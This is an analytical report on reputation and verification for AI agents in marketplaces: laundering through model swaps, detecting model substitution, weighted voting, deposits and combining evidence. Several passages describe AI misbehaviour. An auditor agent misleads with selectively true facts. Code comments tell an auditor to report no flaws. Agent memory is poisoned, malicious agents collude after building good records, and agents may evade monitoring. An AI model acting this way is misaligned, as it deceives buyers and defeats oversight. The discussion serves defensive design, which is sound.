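The search for agreement assumes that raters who seem to disagree are independent. A group that controls several accounts could fake agreement between the two sides. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work for X, estimated this risk by running simulations on past ratings. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness score below the median, fewer than ten extra ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% above the threshold, at a cost of about $30 for one note.

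The estimate covers only the main formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and a newly published note attracts honest raters who may vote it down again. In response to the study, X began comparing a note's overall score with its score among contributors whose ratings X had requested, and the note stays hidden if the two differ too much. A group cannot choose whom X asks, so it needs many more accounts. If X asked one contributor in 100, the estimated cost would rise to about $3,000.

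Hiding a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters, without coordinating, consistently marked down every note they thought helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X normally ignores raters who often disagree with the consensus, but by that point the bad raters had shifted the consensus. The simulation suggests the method is vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how vulnerable X is in practice, because the real share of such raters is unknown and X has other safeguards.

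### True statements that give a false picture

A deceiver can also pass a fact-check without planting anything. Suppose the auditor writes that the payment library's maintainers fixed 40 security flaws this year, more than any rival's maintainers did. This is true, and reliable sources confirm it. The auditor leaves out that users reported 60 flaws, so 20 remain open, while the nearest rival had five, all of which were fixed. A checker that examines each claim separately will find no error, and the company will choose the worse library.

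An agent can also mislead by accurately reporting someone else's false statement. Under the labelling rules of *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misinformation, a claim that someone made a statement is true if they made it, even if the statement itself is false. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it would let the auditor pass after writing that "according to a press release, the laboratory approved the library in May", because the planted press release contains that claim.

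To catch such deception, the company's agent has to check the conclusion that the statements suggest, which here is that the library is safer than its rivals. The agent can list the facts that would settle this, including the number of open flaws, and look them up whether or not the auditor mentioned them. It can also ask the auditor how many flaws remain open. It can then check any answer, and a refusal is suspicious, as in Grossman's example of the seller who will not say how many apples are in the box.

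Community Notes can correct some of these omissions, because a note can add context to a post that contains no false statement. But fewer than 2% of the posts that Grok rated accurate displayed a note labelling them misleading. Some of the posts with such notes may have been true but selective, and in other cases Grok or the note may have been wrong.

A buyer can ask about missing facts only if it knows which ones matter. A company that has never bought such a library may not think to ask about open flaws. But it could invite the makers of a rival library to comment on the auditor's report. Those makers have a strong incentive to mention the 20 open flaws, though they will probably leave out the weaknesses of their own product.

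## Can an AI agent that is copied, altered or hijacked carry a reputation?

A buyer who cannot check every claim in an audit report must rely partly on the auditor's past work. If the auditor is an AI agent, its operator may have replaced the model that did that work. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation therefore cannot govern agents built on language models. They also think reputation does harm, because people will give more important jobs to highly rated agents whose scores mean little.

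### What reputation requires

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop in which a record of past conduct guides hiring, and the resulting rewards and penalties influence later conduct. The loop depends on eight conditions, five of which mainly concern the person or agent with the reputation.

| Condition | Why people usually meet it | Why an AI agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | A person has only one body | Its operator can change the model, instructions, tools or memory and keep the name |
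| Stable behaviour | Character and skill change slowly | One new instruction can make it behave differently |
| Memory | People remember being punished | Its model doesn't learn from jobs, and its operator can erase its notes |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Exclusion and lost income hurt | A penalty causes no lasting change in the model |
| Costly replacement | A new identity means leaving friends and customers behind | A fresh copy takes seconds to start |

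The other three are that the same parties deal with one another repeatedly, that others can observe their behaviour, and that onlookers learn from seeing offenders punished.

Hu and colleagues compare an AI agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. A credit score is attached to the person's name, but the state that earned the good credit may not be the one that borrows next. Courts have never agreed on how to assign responsibility when a person has this disorder.

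They accept that reputation worked in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, where agents kept the same names and configurations and nobody attacked the system. But they doubt that open markets will meet those conditions.

### Three kinds of laundering

Hu and colleagues use "laundering" for ways of separating an agent's record from its conduct.

First, an operator can change an agent's configuration and keep its reputation. An auditing agent might earn good reports with an expensive model before its operator switches it to a cheap one. Its name, key and score stay the same. Under ERC-8004, feedback remains attached to the agent's registered identity whatever software the operator runs. A routine update also leaves the old score in place, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

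An operator can also start afresh by relaunching the same software under a new name, which is a faster form of whitewashing.

In the third kind, an attacker copies a trusted agent. The attacker sends a respected auditor many requests, trains another model to imitate the replies, and offers a modified version under a new name. This seems the least serious threat to a reputation score because the imitation cannot sign with the original's private key. It therefore starts without a score and benefits only if buyers trust it for resembling the original.

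Copies that share a configuration can make a record more informative, because a report on one copy is evidence about the others. But they also let an operator cheat many clients at once. In the earlier example, an auditor's reputation was worth $760, more than the $160 it could save by skipping an audit. An operator that usually handles one audit at a time could start a hundred copies, accept a hundred audits and skip them all, saving $16,000 before the first complaint. A marketplace could prevent this by limiting how many jobs an agent may accept at once.

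### How quickly does a record go out of date?

The argument is strongest when it concerns predicting an agent's behaviour after an unannounced change. Suppose an auditor does a sound job 95% of the time with its usual model and 60% of the time with a cheaper one. If the chance that its operator has switched is *s*, the chance of a sound audit is 0.95 − 0.35*s*. The company needs this chance to be above 90%, so it should hire the auditor only if *s* is below about 14%.

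A record therefore loses value gradually as changes become more likely. Hu and colleagues call an agent's score systematically misleading, rather than just noisy. That would be true if an operator switched models whenever a valuable job arrived, because *s* would be close to 100% on the jobs that matter most. If changes are unrelated to the job, buyers can allow for them by discounting the record.

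The operator may not know about a change either, because many agents use a model that another company hosts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 such services from ten providers over more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply. These normally fluctuate around a steady average, so a lasting jump suggests that something has changed.

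They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per service per year. A hidden flaw may take a year to surface, and at that rate a service has a 58% chance of changing at least once in that time. The rate varied from zero for OpenAI's 19 services to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of the changes. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may not have affected quality.

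*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor that used this model could have lost its reputation through no fault of its operator.

### Who pays the penalty?

Hu and colleagues conclude that sanctions cannot deter misconduct because penalties cannot reform an agent, but this doesn't follow if an operator chooses the agent's configuration and loses money when it performs badly. An agent whose instructions say that it has been punished may write an apology, but the lesson disappears when its operator clears the conversation. The operator still has a reason to choose a good model. An accounting firm can keep its reputation when its staff change because its owners have the same reason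 to hire good replacements.

Hu and colleagues anticipate the comparison with companies and reply that a company's reputation ultimately rests on people who can lose money or jobs, or face prosecution. But this is equally true of an agent with a known operator, and they accept that holding operators accountable works for today's commercial services. They worry that it will become harder. When agents delegate to other agents, the person at the end of the chain may be blamed for something they could not control, and eventually some agents may have no operator at all.

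Buyers can refuse to deal with such agents or ask them for a deposit. An agent that pays for its own computing will also stop running if it loses its customers, whether or not it feels anything.

Hu and colleagues also argue that better models would not solve the problem, because good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration, which the operator can still replace. Agents that learn continually might remember penalties, but their behaviour would also drift more.

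Agents can also respond to sanctions without feeling them, as the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip game did. The sellers that Yang and colleagues tested mostly responded only when their instructions reminded them to, but an operator who saw sales falling could have added that reminder.

How strongly lost business deters an operator depends on how soon clients notice a change. Take *m* and *d* as before, the extra profit per job from a good name and the weight on the next job, and suppose clients discover a cheaper model after *T* jobs. Switching pays if it saves more per job than

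*m* × *d*ᵀ/(1 − *d*ᵀ)

If *m* is $40 and *d* is 0.95, the saving must exceed $760 if clients notice after one job, but only about $22 if they notice after twenty.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how a better reputation attracts more business and so gives an agent more to steal. Suppose an agent charges 5% of the money it handles and could steal half. If it handles $100 in a period, stealing earns it $45 more than the fee, which is not worthwhile if starting again costs $50. If it handles $10,000, stealing earns it $4,500 more. But the larger agent also has more future income to lose, so whether it gains by stealing depends largely on how quickly it could rebuild its business.

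In Gatta and colleagues' model, a cheat that keeps its name may lose less than one that starts again under a new name. Bad reports lower its average rating, but its long record also attracts customers. They therefore stress the need to link misconduct clearly to the offender's name. The model is theoretical, so it cannot show how often real agents face this temptation or give in to it.

### Repairs and what they miss

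If a reputation score belongs to the operator rather than the agent, replacing or renaming the agent no longer removes a bad record, and one agent's misconduct also hurts the operator's other business. But a hundred sound audits with one model are weak evidence of the next model's ability, and an operator could use a good record in proofreading to sell payment audits. Operator scores also require buyers to know who the operator is.

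*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a link to a responsible person with the agent's keys, a fingerprint of its model and a profile of its behaviour. The paper criticises an earlier design that stored a hash of the model but relied on an outside issuer to vouch for it, because a compromised issuer could approve a swapped model unnoticed. Comparing the agent's behaviour with its profile could expose a cheaper substitute model, but would probably miss an auditing agent that behaves normally until it misbehaves on one valuable job.

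An operator can publish a hash of an agent's configuration so that others can tell when it changes. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent to rules, hashes the model's name, the list of tools, and settings such as the instructions. A change in the hash triggers a new review. A marketplace could similarly flag an agent's score when its hash changes. However, the hash stays the same if a provider alters a hosted model without renaming it, and a dishonest operator can publish the hash of one configuration and run another.

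*Binding Agent ID* (2025) addresses the second problem with a cryptographic proof that an agent's local configuration file matches a hash on Ethereum. Hu and colleagues consider this the most serious effort so far. But when a provider hosts the model, a matching file does not show what the provider is running.

**Resetting or discounting the score.** Hu and colleagues suggest resetting an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes, but acknowledge that it is hard to decide how large a change should count. Even correcting a comma in the instructions would change the hash. For an auditor with 90 good reports and 10 bad, a full reset would lower the Beta estimate from 0.89 to 0.50, and the auditor would then need nine good reports in a row to pass the company's 90% threshold. Operators might put off useful updates to avoid this. An auditor with 2 good reports and 8 bad could raise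 its estimate from 0.25 to 0.50 by adding a comma. Bad reports should therefore stay on the agent's record after a reset, or be kept on the operator's record.

A marketplace can instead give less weight to all old reports, which works even if nobody announces that an agent has changed. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, Cairn detected 95% of agents that answered correctly at first and then always wrongly, but only after they had given wrong answers. Flagged agents received little work, so their bad reports lost weight over time. They then attracted new customers until Cairn flagged them again.

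**Attesting what is running.** Secure hardware can show which software an auditor has started, but if the auditor uses a hosted model, the model's provider has to supply an attestation too. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer the model from its replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test to detect providers that answer only some requests with a cheaper model, which no single reply would reveal. With 200 requests, the test detected substitution on 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly accused honest providers up to 6.9% of the time. If one provider in twenty cheated, and the test caught 69% of cheating providers and wrongly accused 6.9% of honest ones, about two thirds of its accusations would be false.

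*AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers for substituting models just because they add their own instructions. It instead examines which tools the model chooses, and it detected every substitution among 630 pairs of models.

All four repairs miss instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. The program under audit could contain a comment telling the auditor to report no flaws. If the auditor obeys, its operator, hash and attestation are still genuine. An attacker can also plant false entries in an agent's memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that did this with 98.2% success just by sending the agent queries.

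### When several agents vote

A buyer can ask several agents the same question, so that one altered agent cannot decide the answer alone. Giving more weight to agents with better records may undo this protection. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which seven honest agents solve a geometry problem correctly, while three malicious agents that have built up good records agree on a wrong answer. If each honest agent has a weight of 1 and each malicious agent a weight of 2.5, the wrong answer wins by 7.5 to 7.

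MiniRep, a system for combining agents' answers, evaluates each agent's current answer as well as its record. It measures how much support the answer has from other agents, uses a small language model to assess whether it looks correct, and checks for signs of manipulation. It immediately reduces the weight of agents with suspicious answers, however good their records are. MiniRep also caps the combined weight of agents built on the same model.

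The cap is necessary because such agents tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula in *Hidden Clones* (2026) says that *n* votes whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.9, ten copies of one model are worth only 1.1 votes.

Agents built on different models are not fully independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of the correlation probably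 reflects events nobody could have foreseen.

Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. In the attacked runs, three of the ten agents were malicious.

| Task | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best other method | Attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
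| Python programming | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

The clearest gain was in mathematics, where none of the four conventional reputation systems beat a simple majority vote when there was no attack. In a set of Python tests where malicious agents built good records before attacking, MiniRep beat every other method in five of eight conditions and tied in two. The margins were only one to three tasks out of 100.

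The experiments compared whole systems, so they do not show how much the cap on related agents contributed. MiniRep also needs information about which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking this from a registry, but a dishonest operator could register three copies of one model as three different ones.

In the main tests, the agents answered without seeing one another's replies. Discussion can make their votes even less independent. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found this with three small open models in *Who Convinced Whom?*. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided them, three copies of a model were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone for as many rounds.

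Batra and colleagues also told agents about the source of an answer. The source's stated track record (strong or poor) influenced the agents more than its stated status (professor or ordinary member of the public). The agents could not check the record, so a deceiver could presumably invent one.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues recommend constraining agents in advance instead of rating them afterwards. Systems would tie each agent's identity to its configuration, monitor its actions, and automatically restrict or stop it if it broke its declared limits. Hu and colleagues present this as a change of direction, not a finished design, and one problem they leave open is that agents may learn to evade the monitoring.

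Such limits suit harms that a buyer can define beforehand. The company could let the auditor read its code only on an isolated computer, which would make it hard for the auditor to pass a hidden flaw to a thief. But no such limit can make the auditor search carefully, so the company still has to predict how good the audit will be. Past results from the same configuration are useful evidence for that. Even the reset that Hu and colleagues propose makes sense only if a reputation has some value between changes.

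Constraints can also make a modest reputation a sufficient deterrent. If isolation prevents the $50,000 theft, the auditor can gain only the $160 it saves by skipping the work. Its reputation, worth $760, is enough to deter that, provided clients find out soon.

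## Which mechanism suits which claim, and how do they combine?

Isolation and reputation together can deter an auditor that neither would deter alone. Buyers will often need to combine mechanisms in this way, because each supports only some of the claims in an audit report.

| Mechanism | Claim it supports best | Cost of faking it | Who the buyer must trust | Newcomers | Cost per use | Privacy | Typical failure |
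|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation score | Past conduct | Under a cent on an open registry, about $19 for an Amazon review | The raters and whoever calculates the score | Start with no record | Almost nothing | Can reveal who bought what | The agent cheats on a large job |
| Vouch | Whatever the voucher knows at first hand | Nothing from false accounts; a bribe or months of work for a real one | The voucher | Need friends | A little of the voucher's time | Reveals who knows whom | The voucher hardly knows the agent |
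| Credential | Identity and authority | The cost of fooling, bribing or hacking the issuer | The issuer | Can apply on their first day | Almost nothing to check, though the issuer's test may be expensive | Can reveal one fact and hide the rest | The signature is valid but the statement is wrong or out of date |
| Deposit | A promise that someone can judge | The deposit, if the cheat is caught | The judge | Need money | Interest, plus the judge's fee in a dispute | A dispute may expose confidential work | Cheating pays more than the deposit |
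| Direct evidence | A result that the buyer can check | About as much as doing the work, if the check is thorough | Whoever designed the check | Compete equally | From a fraction of a cent to more than the job itself | May expose code, data or methods | The check misses what matters |

The effort needed to fake trustworthiness can vary more within a mechanism than between mechanisms. An agent can vouch for itself from a false account with almost no effort, while the XZ Utils attacker spent two years earning a real position of trust. A buyer that knows only that an auditor "has vouches" therefore knows very little about how hard they would be to fake.

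A deposit can help a buyer even if the buyer learns nothing about the seller. A bad audit costs the company $9,000. If the company received a forfeited deposit of $8,000, it would lose only $1,000, the same amount it gains from a good audit, so it would break even on average with an auditor that had a 50% chance of doing a sound job. If it could prove only half of the bad audits, its average loss from a bad audit would be $5,000, and the auditor would need an 83% chance of doing a sound job for the company to break even. But borrowing $8,000 for a year at 10% would cost the auditor $800, far more than its $40 profit. An insurer could spread the risk over many auditors, but it would need evidence about each of them to set a premium.

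Direct evidence requires the least trust but may require the most disclosure. To show how thoroughly it searched, an auditor might have to reveal methods that its competitors could copy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs for such cases, though these still require too much computation for the audit.

### Combining signals

Suppose a market has 1,000 sellers, of whom 800 are honest and do sound work. The odds that a randomly chosen seller is honest are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. A new signal changes the odds as follows:

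new odds = old odds × (share of honest sellers with the signal / share of dishonest sellers with it)

If 800 of 1,000 sellers are honest, the odds that a given seller is honest are 4 to 1. If 90% of honest sellers and 60% of dishonest ones have high scores, a high score raises those odds to 4 × 0.9/0.6, or 6 to 1. If 95% of honest sellers and 10% of dishonest ones pass a test, whatever their score, the odds for a high scorer that also passes are 6 × 0.95/0.1, or 57 to 1, because 684 honest sellers and 12 dishonest ones have both signals. The test raises the odds more than the score does, since passing it would alone give odds of 38 to 1.

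Multiplying in this way assumes that, among dishonest sellers, those with high scores are no more likely than the others to pass the test. This may be false if the same company runs the test and calculates the scores. Suppose ten of the 200 dishonest sellers have bribed that company and get both signals. The overall rates are still 60% and 10%, but about 16 dishonest sellers now have both signals instead of 12, and the odds are 43 to 1.

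More checks by the same company cannot solve this, because the ten sellers will pass all of them. Even if all the honest sellers passed and all the other dishonest ones failed, the odds that a seller who passed is honest would be only 800 to 10, or 80 to 1.

A second signal can even count against a seller. If everyone who stole the test answers also bought good ratings, all 20 dishonest sellers that passed would have good ratings. The odds that a seller with both signals is honest would then be 684 to 20, or about 34 to 1, slightly lower than for a seller known only to have passed.

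Before treating two signals as independent evidence, a buyer should ask whether a single bribe, stolen key or false identity could produce both. Separate accounts are poor evidence of separate sources. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who linked Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person.

### How much evidence is enough?

A purchase is worthwhile when the odds that the seller is honest exceed the buyer's loss from a dishonest seller divided by the buyer's gain from an honest one. The table applies this rule to three purchases.

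| Purchase | Gain if honest | Loss if dishonest | Odds needed | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-cent data query | 2 cents | 1 cent | 0.5 to 1 | None beyond the starting odds of 4 to 1 |
| Code audit | $1,000 | $9,000 | 9 to 1 | A passed test |
| $100,000 paid in advance for goods | $2,000 | $100,000 | 50 to 1 | A high score and a passed test, if they are independent |

**The data query.** One seller in five is dishonest and each bad answer costs the buyer one cent, so even a perfect check would save only 0.2 cents per query on average. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend skipping elaborate safeguards for short, predictable tasks where little can go wrong. But a false answer could cost far more than the buyer paid for it, for example if the buyer's agent makes a $10,000 trade based on a share price it bought for one cent.

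In the code audit, a high score shows which auditors are worth testing, but it isn't enough to justify hiring one. Testing a high scorer before hiring is worth up to $686 to the company. Testing a low scorer is worth only $25, because the odds are only 1 to 1 before the test and 9.5 to 1 after a pass. If the test costs $100, the company should test only high scorers.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies how a buyer can use a cheap check to decide when to pay for a better one. In the model, the buyer cannot see which language model a provider uses, so the provider is tempted to substitute a cheaper one. The buyer announces in advance which results of the cheap check will trigger the better check and what it will pay the provider in each case. On question-answering and programming data, these contracts did better than contracts that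 could not adapt.

Inspection can also use up the whole benefit of a deal. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the buyer, but the inspection needed to confirm that the provider used it costs another 1, which leaves the buyer with no net gain.

If the signals are independent and the odds are 57 to 1, the buyer can expect to gain about $240 from the large payment. If the ten bribes reduce the odds to 43 to 1, it can expect to lose about $300. The decision to send $100,000 shouldn't depend on such a small change in the assumptions.

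Limiting the loss would help the buyer more here than adding the test. The buyer could pay in ten instalments of $10,000, sending each only after the goods covered by the last have arrived. A cheat could then take at most $10,000, so the buyer would need odds of only 5 to 1, which a high score provides.

Large payments also make the evidence less reliable. The 10% pass rate comes from ordinary dishonest sellers, but a seller that hopes to steal $100,000 can spend much more on passing. If half of such sellers could pass, a high score and a passed test would give odds of only 11.4 to 1. The buyer needs to know how well a signal works when this much money is at stake, but such data will often be scarce.

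### Three frameworks for choosing safeguards

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, describe six bases for trust between agents:

- **Claim:** what an agent says about itself.
- **Brief:** credentials and endorsements.
- **Proof:** cryptographic and other verifiable evidence.
- **Stake:** deposits and insurance.
- **Reputation:** feedback on past conduct.
- **Constraint:** limits on what an agent can do.

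They then divide actions into four levels by the harm they could cause. Self-descriptions and any available credentials are enough for public queries. Small, reversible payments require signed instructions and small deposits. Actions with serious consequences require strong proofs or agreement among several checkers, with deposits or insurance matched to the worst possible loss. Life-critical actions require all the safeguards, including human oversight.

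Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, focus on the task, asking how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily the client can check the result. They propose three kinds of reputation record: a ledger of completed tasks, a collection of signed credentials for particular skills, and a score for how clearly an agent explains its reasoning and how well it follows safety rules. This score could reward convincing explanations rather than true ones because, as they note elsewhere, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

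Reid and colleagues, in the Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for the Australian government, start from who governs the agents. An organisation that runs both agents knows where they came from. Agreed common rules or a shared platform can support trust between two organisations. On the open internet there may be neither, so they advise treating every counterparty as untrusted. An organisation can restrict its agent to narrow tasks there, or rely on voluntary standards and shared services that are mostly still immature.

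All three frameworks call for using several safeguards, making them stronger where more harm is possible, and granting only the permissions a task needs. ERC-8004, by De Rossi and colleagues, also matches safeguards to the possible harm, with examples ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis.

They differ most over reputation. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with good reputations more freedom, while those with poor ones would face spending limits and mandatory oversight. Hu and Rong would use reputation to rank agents and decide how often to check them, but "never [as] a single gate". Reid and colleagues say a reputation system must resist fake identities and encourage negative reports, and that no system in use does both. (Hu and Rong have since become more sceptical, arguing with Van Kleek in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation cannot govern agents built on language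 models.)

Giving reputable agents more freedom saves money on checks, but it also gives them more to gain from cheating. Tomašev and colleagues limit this risk by granting access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task, with human approval where appropriate. They would also revoke an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation score dropped suddenly. On a registry such as ERC-8004, a rival could trigger this revocation by spending a few cents on fake bad ratings.

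Hu and Rong's requirements for serious actions would be hard to meet in the audit because cryptographic proofs and a deposit equal to the worst possible loss would both cost far too much for a $200 job. Their advice to limit an agent's access is more practical.

### Which recommendations have been tested?

None of the three papers reports a test of its whole framework. Hu and Rong compare the designs of existing protocols, Tomašev and colleagues draw on earlier research, and Reid and colleagues combine a literature review with industry consultations. Experiments by other researchers bear on some individual recommendations.

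| Recommendation | Relevant experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on agents' claims about themselves | Prakash's simulation with ten agents | Choosing the highest claim did worse than choosing at random |
| Track agents' past conduct | Ren and colleagues' games with 20 agents | Reputation and gossip raised cooperation from 9% to 93% in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Attach deposits to specific claims | Lei and colleagues' simulated market | Misrepresented sales fell from 13% to 3% |
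| Reward checkers who agree with the majority | Gao and colleagues' game with sweets, which used a related payment rule | Many groups agreed on an uninformative answer |
| Require more safeguards as potential harm rises | None of the experiments covered here | Unknown |

Reid and colleagues cite the games by Ren and colleagues in support of reputation systems, but those games had no fake identities. They also cite the same games as evidence that language models pass on too much praise. However, most agents in the energy-saving game were cooperating by the end, so some of the praise was probably deserved.

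Tomašev and colleagues suggest rewarding agreement, which they hope will make checking by language models more reliable. The game with sweets is a reason for caution, though its players were people and its payment rule was not a simple majority vote.

### Should a platform decide who can sell?

Whoever controls entry to a market also affects a buyer's starting odds. Suppose a platform gives the test to the 1,000 sellers before admitting them. It admits 760 honest sellers and 20 dishonest ones, so a buyer's odds of meeting an honest seller start at 38 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Testing a seller once also serves all of that seller's customers, whereas buyers in an open market may have to pay for their own tests.

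An open market admits the 40 honest sellers that the platform wrongly rejected, but it also lets dishonest sellers open many accounts. If each of the 200 dishonest sellers opens ten, buyers face 800 honest accounts and 2,000 dishonest ones, and the starting odds that an account is honest fall to 0.4 to 1. Even a high score and a passed test would then raise the odds to only 5.7 to 1, too low for the audit.

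A platform can also punish sellers by withholding payments or banning an operator and all its agents. It can see patterns across sellers that no single buyer would notice, such as competitors raising their prices together. Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment nobody has the authority to stop a failure that spreads across several registries or marketplaces.

These powers can serve the platform's own interests. A platform that takes 10% of each $200 audit earns $10,000 a year from a dishonest auditor with 500 jobs. It would lose that income by banning the auditor, and most of the harm from not banning it falls on the auditor's clients. A platform that sells audits itself could also rank its own above its rivals'. A seller banned by mistake may lose its reputation along with its customers if it cannot take its record elsewhere.

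Hu and Rong see a risk of this kind in the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025. Its early reliance on lists of approved participants makes joining harder and may concentrate power in a few platforms. Kroehl accepts that a central provider can enforce rules well within its own domain, but objects that everyone has to trust it. Ramji and colleagues add that human reviewers cannot keep up with the number of new services.

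A platform can reduce these concerns by publishing its entry rules, allowing independent appeals and giving sellers signed records they can use elsewhere. Competing organisations can also share information without handing control to one company. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. Marketplaces could similarly share warnings about dishonest operators, though a mistaken warning could then shut an honest operator out of all of them.

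A market can apply different entry rules to different jobs. It could let anyone sell one-cent queries but require auditors to pass a test and identify their operators. A seller's ratings from queries should then count for little when it applies to do audits.

Competition may still push sellers to skip expensive checks to charge less. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety could become a luxury good, and propose mandatory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data. A platform can refuse to list sellers that skip these checks. In an open market, buyers would have to insist on the checks themselves unless a regulator could enforce them.
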